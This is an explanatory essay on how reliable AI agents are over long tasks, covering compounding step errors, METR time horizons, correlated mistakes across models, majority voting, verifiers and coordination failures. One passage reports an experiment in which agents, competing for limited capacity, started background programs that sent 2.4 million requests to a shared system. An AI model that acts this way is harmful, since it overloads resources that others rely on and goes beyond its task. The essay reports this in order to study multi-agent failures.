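Checking matters more in a long task because every step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose booking the trip to Lisbon takes 40 steps, such as opening a page, reading a fare or filling in a form. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the trip, it succeeds 67% of the time. With 400 steps, it would succeed 2% of the time.

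### The argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning in a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Today's main language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each token from the ones before it. LeCun argued that each token carries some risk of taking the answer off course, and that the answer does not come back once this happens. If each step succeeds with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows unless p is exactly 1.

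Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to work out how long a task an agent can complete. For a chosen success rate s, the horizon H is the number of steps at which pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
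|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost equal to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors therefore completes tasks about ten times as long at the same 50% success rate.

Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula LeCun took as bad news also implies that small gains in step accuracy can let models complete much longer tasks. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% looks trivial on a benchmark of short questions, but it doubles the 50% horizon from 34 steps to 69. Doubling the horizon from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 requires step accuracy to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. Each gain is smaller than the last, so progress on short questions can appear to slow while the length of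 task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

According to the formula, tasks must be much shorter when the user needs high reliability. An agent with 99.9% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but for a 99% chance of success, the task can be only about 10 steps long.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally likely to fail, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. None of these is quite true of real agents.

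Errors are not independent if they cluster in certain tasks, and the formula can then greatly underestimate the success rate on very long tasks. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and has 98% step accuracy on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so the formula gives a 0.1% chance of completing a 690-step task. The agent would actually complete about half of such tasks, because it makes no mistakes on that half.

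Steps also differ in how easily they go wrong and how much they matter. An agent is more likely to misread a fare's luggage rules than to fail to open the airline's page, and opening the wrong page does little harm. If only five of the 40 steps could spoil the trip, and each had a 1% chance of doing so, the agent would succeed 95% of the time. This is even more true of tokens. In the answers about Richard Feynman that Horace He collected, the first difference was a single token, and both versions were right.

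The third assumption matters most, because developers can do something about it. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. If it repaired 99% of its mistakes, the horizon would be about 6,900 steps.

Repairing 90% of errors is hard if the agent has to judge its own work, because agents can be overconfident when they review, as Kaddour and colleagues found. It is much easier when ordinary software can check the work. The agent also has to make the repair before any step that cannot be undone.

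Reliable checks let an agent complete a long task with few extra steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If a program tests the work after every ten steps and the agent redoes any block that fails, the agent can expect to finish after about 111 steps, because each block has a 90% chance of passing and so takes 1.1 attempts on average. This works only if the errors are random, since an agent that makes the same mistake every time will keep failing the same block. Another approach is to split a task into very small steps and have several runs vote on each one.

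### An experiment with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues investigated whether step accuracy stays constant over a long task. They distinguish planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. In their example, a booking agent's plan is to check each flight's times, luggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts and then choose. An agent could fail because it made a bad plan, lacked some knowledge or carried out a good plan badly. To test execution alone, the researchers gave the models the plan and the knowledge.

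Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the researchers gave it one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and state the new total. It did not have to choose the words or remember anything not in front of it.

The first tests used seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

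Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the task didn't require the extra knowledge that people often use to explain large models' advantage. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may contain several internal routes to the same answer, so one can make up for an error in another.

The researchers also measured whether each new total was right given the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. This accuracy fell as a run went on. One possible cause was the growing context, since models tend to do worse with longer inputs. The other was the increasing presence of the model's own mistakes in that context.

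To separate the effect of task length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

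Self-conditioning fits how models are pre-trained. They learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so they are likely to follow a page of wrong sums with another wrong sum. Even Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion weights, became less accurate as the researchers added errors to the history, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct.

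Self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake in a run, because the context contains no earlier mistakes. In a running total, that first mistake also makes the result wrong, whatever happens afterwards. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where the agent can recover from a mistake, such as a search for hotels, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

### What reasoning changes

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training rewards right answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a text as it began. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning the researchers read, the models worked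 out each turn without referring to their previous answers.

Simpler remedies had mixed results. Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning did not prevent self-conditioning, and asking it to check its answers helped only partly. Removing earlier turns from its context did help, much as starting a new conversation helped the models that Laban and colleagues tested.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that models could add up correctly in one turn at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the horizon formula held, GPT-5's step accuracy would be 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 99.81%. A benchmark that tested single steps would show little difference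 between these two models, though GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task is artificial. A few lines of code can add the numbers perfectly, and a well-designed agent would use them. Real tasks also offer many possible actions and often more than one good plan. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning also affects agents on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA and a simulated online shop. They expect that more training on such tasks could change the results, since the design of these networks does not make self-conditioning inevitable.

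### Measuring length in human time

Steps are easy to count in a running total but not in most real work, where one agent may do with a single command what takes another ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed measuring a task by how long it takes a person, and METR now uses this measure. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

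METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. METR then fits a curve to an agent's results on all the tasks. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

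A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is one like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

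The human completion times are a weak point. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that if METR's times were consistently wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would hardly change, because the same error would affect old and new models alike.

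The tests are also no longer hard enough to measure agents precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) notes that correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Do agents have a half-life?

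In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the pⁿ argument with minutes in place of steps. The half-life h is the 50% horizon, and the horizon for any other success rate s is h × log₂(1/s). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time could complete tasks of about 3 hours 13 minutes 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of under nine minutes.

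Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data reasonably well, even though it has only one adjustable number. The model is also consistent with Hägele and colleagues' finding that results vary more between runs when agents take more actions. But METR's 80% horizons test the model directly, and it has fitted them less well as agents have improved. The table's figures for the first two AI models come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February 2026, before the correction.

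| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon that METR estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

The most likely explanation is that agents fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose an agent always fails 15% of tasks, however short, and has a constant failure rate per minute on the rest. Its 80% horizon would be only about a ninth of its 50% horizon. It would have no 99% horizon, because it could not complete even the shortest tasks more than 85% of the time. GPT-5 also always completed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others of similar length, which suggests that the kind of task matters as much as its length.

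*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives more evidence against a constant failure rate. Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming how difficulty depends on length. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. With a constant failure rate, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

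The failure rate may even fall during a task, since an agent that has got halfway has probably understood what to do. In Laban, Schnabel and Neville's tests of document editing, GPT-5 scored 48 out of 100 after 20 edits and Kimi K2.5 scored 64. Both would have scored about 39 if every pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first pair. However, these scores measure damage to a document, not how often the models succeeded.

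Ord's model is still a useful rough guide to how quickly the horizon shrinks when a user demands more reliability. For the agents in the table, the horizon shrank faster than the model predicts.

### Why nobody publishes a 99% horizon

A user who gives an agent a credit card probably cares more about its 99% horizon than its 50% one. To measure the 99% horizon, METR would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on accurately. Faulty tasks are also an obstacle, because if METR counted its 228 tasks equally, three impossible tasks would keep even a perfect agent below 99%.

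Nobody can safely estimate a model's 99% horizon from the 50% and 80% horizons that METR reports. For GPT-5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes when calculated from the 50% horizon, and just over one minute from the 80% horizon. Fitting METR's type of curve through both points gives about 30 seconds. These estimates differ by up to a factor of four, and there are too few data on such short tasks to choose between them. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the other two, since those have followed very similar trends.

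### METR's results in November 2026

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

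Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). The original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months. Most of this change was already visible in January, when METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

When failure is unacceptable, even a model with a 27-hour horizon may be reliable enough only for short tasks. If its failure rate were constant, its 99% horizon would be about 23 minutes, and the earlier results suggest the true figure is lower.

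METR also tested work that depends on judgment and is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests, based on a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

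One reason models are weaker at judgment than at tasks such as programming is that reinforcement learning is much harder to use when it takes months to see whether a decision was good, as with the choice of a research direction. Quick feedback also helps during the task itself. A programming agent that introduces a bug can run the tests, see the failure and fix it. An agent that designs a poor evaluation gets no error message, so it is likely to build on its mistake. Models may therefore do worse on tasks that require judgment partly because they have less chance to find and fix their mistakes.

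### Horizons on companies' own work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, which most jobs lack. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

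OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that its own researchers' agents had become more successful since January on tasks of various lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main figures from a second OpenAI report, published under the same title in November. Agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only about 25% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

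Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than benchmarks imply. He starts from an estimate that the best models in September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of that length. This is 133 times his central figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his figure for Google's, which implies horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both measures. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had predicted.

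Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report on that model, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. It also found that people remained involved even where agents had taken over some parts of the work. These findings are consistent with agents handling only tasks of modest length, but research could also fail to speed up for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

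The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is not a METR measurement. It comes from converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's hours, and METR itself warned that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR and OpenAI also measure different things:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal measure, as of September |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, mostly software, with precise instructions | Whatever researchers asked their agents to do |
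| Length of a task | The time taken by skilled people new to the project, or an estimate | An estimate of how long a person would take |
| Who decides whether the agent succeeded | Automatic scoring, with people checking for cheating | An AI classifier, leaving out uncertain cases |
| Human help | None | Allowed, and counted separately |

Some of these differences would produce a gap even if an agent performed equally well in both settings. METR's contractors have never seen the project before, so a task that takes them eight hours might take an employee two. The same work would then count as a longer task in METR's test than at OpenAI. Researchers may also make impossible or unclear requests, whereas METR removes faulty tasks when it finds them.

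The example of an agent that can never do 15% of tasks shows that impossible requests affect the 80% horizon especially strongly. The gap looks smaller at 50%. A curve of METR's type that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours would cross 50% at a little over two hours. METR's best figure of 27 hours is about 12 times that, though the comparison is rough because the two figures may not come from the same models.

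Naam is therefore right that users should not read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand over, but his ratio of 133 does not measure how much benchmarks overstate what agents can do. The companies' figures are closer to what a user experiences, because real requests are often vague and some cannot be met. But those figures also include a safeguard that many users would not have, because an OpenAI researcher who steps in to correct an agent repairs an error that might otherwise have ruined the task. Someone who leaves four agents to book a trip to Lisbon will not be there to step in, so another agent or a program has to find the mistakes.

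## Redundancy: when one model can catch another's mistakes

Engineers often make a system dependable through redundancy, which means giving several parts the same job so that the system still works when one fails. For the trip to Lisbon, three agents could each work out the total price, and the booker could accept a figure that at least two report. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote gets more accurate as voters are added and approaches certainty. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a computer could in principle work reliably with unreliable components, by running many copies of each operation and taking the majority result. This also requires the components to fail independently, and not too often.

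### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy. A majority vote is wrong if at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that all three models get the same 8% of questions wrong. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, so it also errs on about 2.2% of the remaining questions. The vote fails on that 8% and on about 0.1% more, so its error rate is 8.1%. Adding two models removes less than a fifth of the errors, and adding a hundred more that fail on the same questions could not bring the rate below 8%.

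The votes can also come from repeated runs of one model, which helps only if its errors vary between runs. Agent B, which has a 75% chance of success on every task, would reach 84% with a majority vote of three runs and 95% with nine. Agent A always fails the same quarter of its tasks, so voting leaves it at 75%. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as votes are added, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On the other questions, adding votes makes a wrong answer more likely to win.

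Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gets a long sum right only 40% of the time, but no single wrong total comes up more than 10% of the time, the right total will usually win the vote.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

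Models agreed more if they had the same developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while making one model more accurate by one standard deviation added about 5. Upgrading every model on a panel may therefore make each one more accurate but make their remaining mistakes more alike.

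Some of this agreement comes from the tests rather than the models. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will all choose the correct answer and be counted as sharing a mistake. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, as Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge. But if most models choose the same wrong option, a vote among them will still fail, whatever led them to it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli treated their majority view as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is

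n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models always err together. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. With the same φ, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) later tested 32 models on the same kind of task and still found only about two effective votes.

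Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 94% of the time, but the panel was right only 72% of the time. Even its unanimous verdicts were wrong one time in eleven. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" are reasonable minority readings. But the same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 effective votes, so people's departures from the majority view were much less alike.

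A vote among models can even do worse than the best single model. The table adds a result from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) to Kohli's three tests.

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same question, other sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation fits a story? (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
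| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison favors the single model, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results. The best judge was Qwen3-32B in the first test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second. A developer with records from similar tasks can choose a good model in advance, but a developer without them may still be safer using a vote.

### Mixing models from different makers

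Using models from different makers adds some independence. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They assumed that a hidden score lies behind each vote and estimated how strongly these scores correlate. The median correlation between repeated runs of one model was 1.00, and taking a vote among three runs brought almost no benefit. The average correlation between models from different families was about 0.6. This agrees well with Kohli's result, because a correlation of 0.6 between hidden scores corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.4 for models that are right about two-thirds of the time.

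Li and Hai also derive the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the panel grows:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For models with 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 4.9%, so a very large mixed panel would make about half as many errors as a single model. This is a simplification that treats all members as equally accurate and equally correlated.

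Someone spending money may prefer a stricter rule than a majority vote. Suppose each of five checkers approves 25% of bad bookings, and the booker pays only if all five approve. Independent checkers would let through about one bad booking in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.6, Li and Hai's model implies that they would let through about one in 20. That is still much better than one checker, though the rule also blocks more good bookings. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the required number of approvals based on the loss from each kind of mistake reduced losses by 13% compared with a majority vote. Also accounting for correlation increased the reduction to 16%.

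Whether models come from different companies is only a rough guide to which ones to combine. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Errors correlated at 0.59 to 0.73 between models in the same family and at 0.46 to 0.58 between models in different families. Together, the 17 models were worth no more than 3.6 independent voters.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a better guide to which models make different mistakes. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, as a computer does to make a zip file. Two responses that share patterns take up less space together than two that do not. They then subtracted the part of this effect due only to the responses' length and mix of characters. Pairs of models that remained far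 apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Five-model panels chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable panels. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning did not help in the same way.

The gain is modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test agents that use tools. But the study of 32 judges supports the same conclusion. Its six most accurate models mostly duplicated each other, and panels improved when the researchers replaced one or two of them with models ranked 15th or lower.

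### When every agent makes the same choice

Different models also produce similar outputs when there is no right answer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that 16 models produced the equivalent of only 1.69 distinct formulations of a case, compared with 1.43 for one model run 16 times.

Agents running on the same model can make the same choices, which matters when they act at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on the same model began building a game together. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and give it any name, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop".

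In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The tactic might have helped a single agent, but it failed when they all used it.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. Even so, the experiments suggest that a backup agent with the same model and instructions is likely to respond to a problem in the same way as the agent it replaces.

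### A million steps without a mistake

The most impressive success for voting comes from a puzzle. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed every one correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Their method, MAKER, works as follows:

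1. A new agent handles each move. It gets the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replies with the next move and the new position.
2. The software runs the model several times on each move, until one reply has three more votes than any other.
3. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and runs the model again.

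Suppose that a reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies are the same, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right reply wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table uses this formula to find the lead needed for a 95% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Accuracy of one reply | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
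| 60% | 42 | about 210 |
| 90% | 8 | about 10 |
| 99% | 4 | about 4 |
| 99.9% | 3 | about 3 |

Without voting, even 99.9% accuracy on each move would leave practically no chance of success. The vote lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move. Cutting the task into single moves is essential because if each agent made many moves, its whole sequence would have to match another agent's to count as the same vote, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

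The run still needed over three million replies, because every move took at least three. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by estimating the cost of the whole task from a sample of moves. They calculated that GPT-4.1 mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered, including more advanced ones that make fewer errors.

The formula assumes independent errors, which the researchers checked by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves. The model got no move wrong in both runs. But the full task contained a few much harder moves, one of which took 18 votes. In the published wrong replies for that move, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed an illegal move.

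Discarding suspicious replies helped with such cases. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so removing them hardly changed average accuracy, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Those are the moves where voting is most likely to pick the wrong answer.

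### Why the puzzle suits the method

The Towers of Hanoi is nearly ideal for voting because the moves are all alike, each has one right answer, and a few lines of text contain everything an agent must know to make it. The researchers also supplied the strategy, since they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, whose lab led the work, leaves planning and creative reasoning for later. A short ordinary program can solve the puzzle without any model.

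Most work is less uniform. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives the example of an agent that puts a sale in the wrong category, which can mislead the agents that choose the tax rate and decide whether an exemption applies. Voting on the category would help only if most of the votes were right. Planning a trip to Lisbon has no complete list of steps, and two good agents may choose different hotels.

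Meyerson and colleagues have begun to address planning. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide up a multiplication, and the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly. This extends the method, but multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways of dividing it up.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, say that a similar method works for business tasks such as checking invoices, routing customer complaints and analysing contracts. The researchers work for Lyzr, a company that sells software for building agents. Their system divides a task into small actions and gives each one to five agents that run on a mixture of models. It groups replies with similar meanings and adds up to eight more agents if the vote is close. The researchers report 3.4 errors per million actions, the standard that manufacturers call Six Sigma, using models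 that are each wrong 5% of the time.

The paper does not show that anyone observed this error rate. It gives no number of trials, and its appendix derives the rates from the formula for independent errors. Confirming a rate that low would take nearly 900,000 actions without an error. The figure also does not match the formula, which gives about one error per million for 13 agents.

Correlated errors would make the real rate much higher. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at 0.08, far below Kohli's 0.39 on a different task. Even at 0.08, their theorem for correlated errors guarantees only an error rate below about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. Adding agents can't fix this, because nearly all of that 0.4% comes from cases where every agent makes the same mistake. The system also collects more votes only when the first five disagree, so it would accept a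 mistake that all five share.

The paper is more useful for showing how disagreement between agents can flag cases for human review. About 11% of actions had a close vote. In one example, the agents split three to two on how serious a security problem was, which prompted a person to review the case. A split vote is a better warning than a single model's stated confidence if that model reports the same confidence every time. But agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, as Kohli's unanimous errors show.

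### Ways to check a result

Unlike a vote, which only compares answers with each other, a verifier checks an answer against something else, such as a rule, a test or the airline's own page, so it can pick out a right answer that most models missed. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, although the majority was right on only 84.3%. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, and the higher figure doesn't mean the models knew the answers that the majority missed, since 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

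| Verifier | Independence | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, run again | Low | One more run | Any mistake the model usually makes |
| Another model | Partial, and higher if it looks at different evidence | One run, perhaps of a dearer model | Mistakes that both models make, and wrong work that looks convincing |
| Tests in ordinary code | High, unless the agent wrote the tests | Some work to write, then almost nothing | Whatever the tests do not cover |
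| A formal proof | Very high for the property it proves | A lot of work to write, but little to check | A badly chosen property, and anything outside it |
| A person | High, unless they rely on the agent's summary | The slowest, and often the dearest | Details that a tired or hurried reader skips |

A checker's independence depends on the evidence it reads as well as the model it uses. A checker using another company's model will still miss the searcher's €210 mistake if it reads only the summary, while a checker using the same model as the searcher may find the mistake if it reads the airline's page.

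A model that relies on its own knowledge is a particularly weak judge of stronger models. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

Tests and proofs avoid that problem but cover less than they seem to. A booking program may pass all its tests and still fail on 29 February if none of them uses that date. *DIANOIA* (2026) describes some programming tasks as having "complete verification" because software can run and test the code, but this verification is complete only relative to the tests. A proof covers every case, but only of the property it states, so a proof that a program never exceeds the budget may not show that it books the right dates.

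It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least work and is independent of the likely mistake. In the Towers of Hanoi, a few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move that kept winning votes. For the trip, ordinary code can compare dates, names and the total price with the user's request, and another model can read the hotel's description for signs of stairs. The user then needs to look only at the remaining questions, ideally before the booker pays.

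### When checking is easier than doing

Verifiers are most useful when checking a result takes much less work than producing it. This is common when a task involves searching many possibilities for one that meets a clear condition. Finding flights and a hotel for under €1,200 may mean comparing hundreds of offers, but checking a proposed trip means reading two prices and adding them up. The checker can therefore be a much simpler program than the searcher.

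Repeated attempts also become much more valuable when a verifier can reliably recognise success before anyone pays. Agent B succeeds 95% of the time with a vote among nine runs, but 99.6% of the time with such a verifier and only four attempts.

If the user asks for the cheapest trip, checking the first agent's answer is no easier than finding it. The price of one trip does not show whether a cheaper one exists, so the checker has to search all the offers again. If it searches the same travel site as the first agent, it will miss any cheaper flight that the site does not list.

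## Coordination: dividing one task among several models

A developer can divide a task among several agents so that each does a different part, instead of having several models do or check the same work. The agents can then work at the same time, each with a short context, but their parts have to fit together. A coordination failure occurs when the group fails even though each agent did its own part acceptably.

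Suppose the planner splits the search for the Lisbon trip between two agents. One looks for the cheapest flights on the right dates, and the other for a well-reviewed hotel near the centre for under €700. The first finds flights for two at €420, landing at 23:40 on Friday. The second finds a guesthouse at €660 for the three nights, where reception closes at 22:00. The checker confirms the dates, the number of travellers and the total of €1,080, and the booker pays. Each agent followed its instructions, but the travellers land after reception has closed and are locked out.

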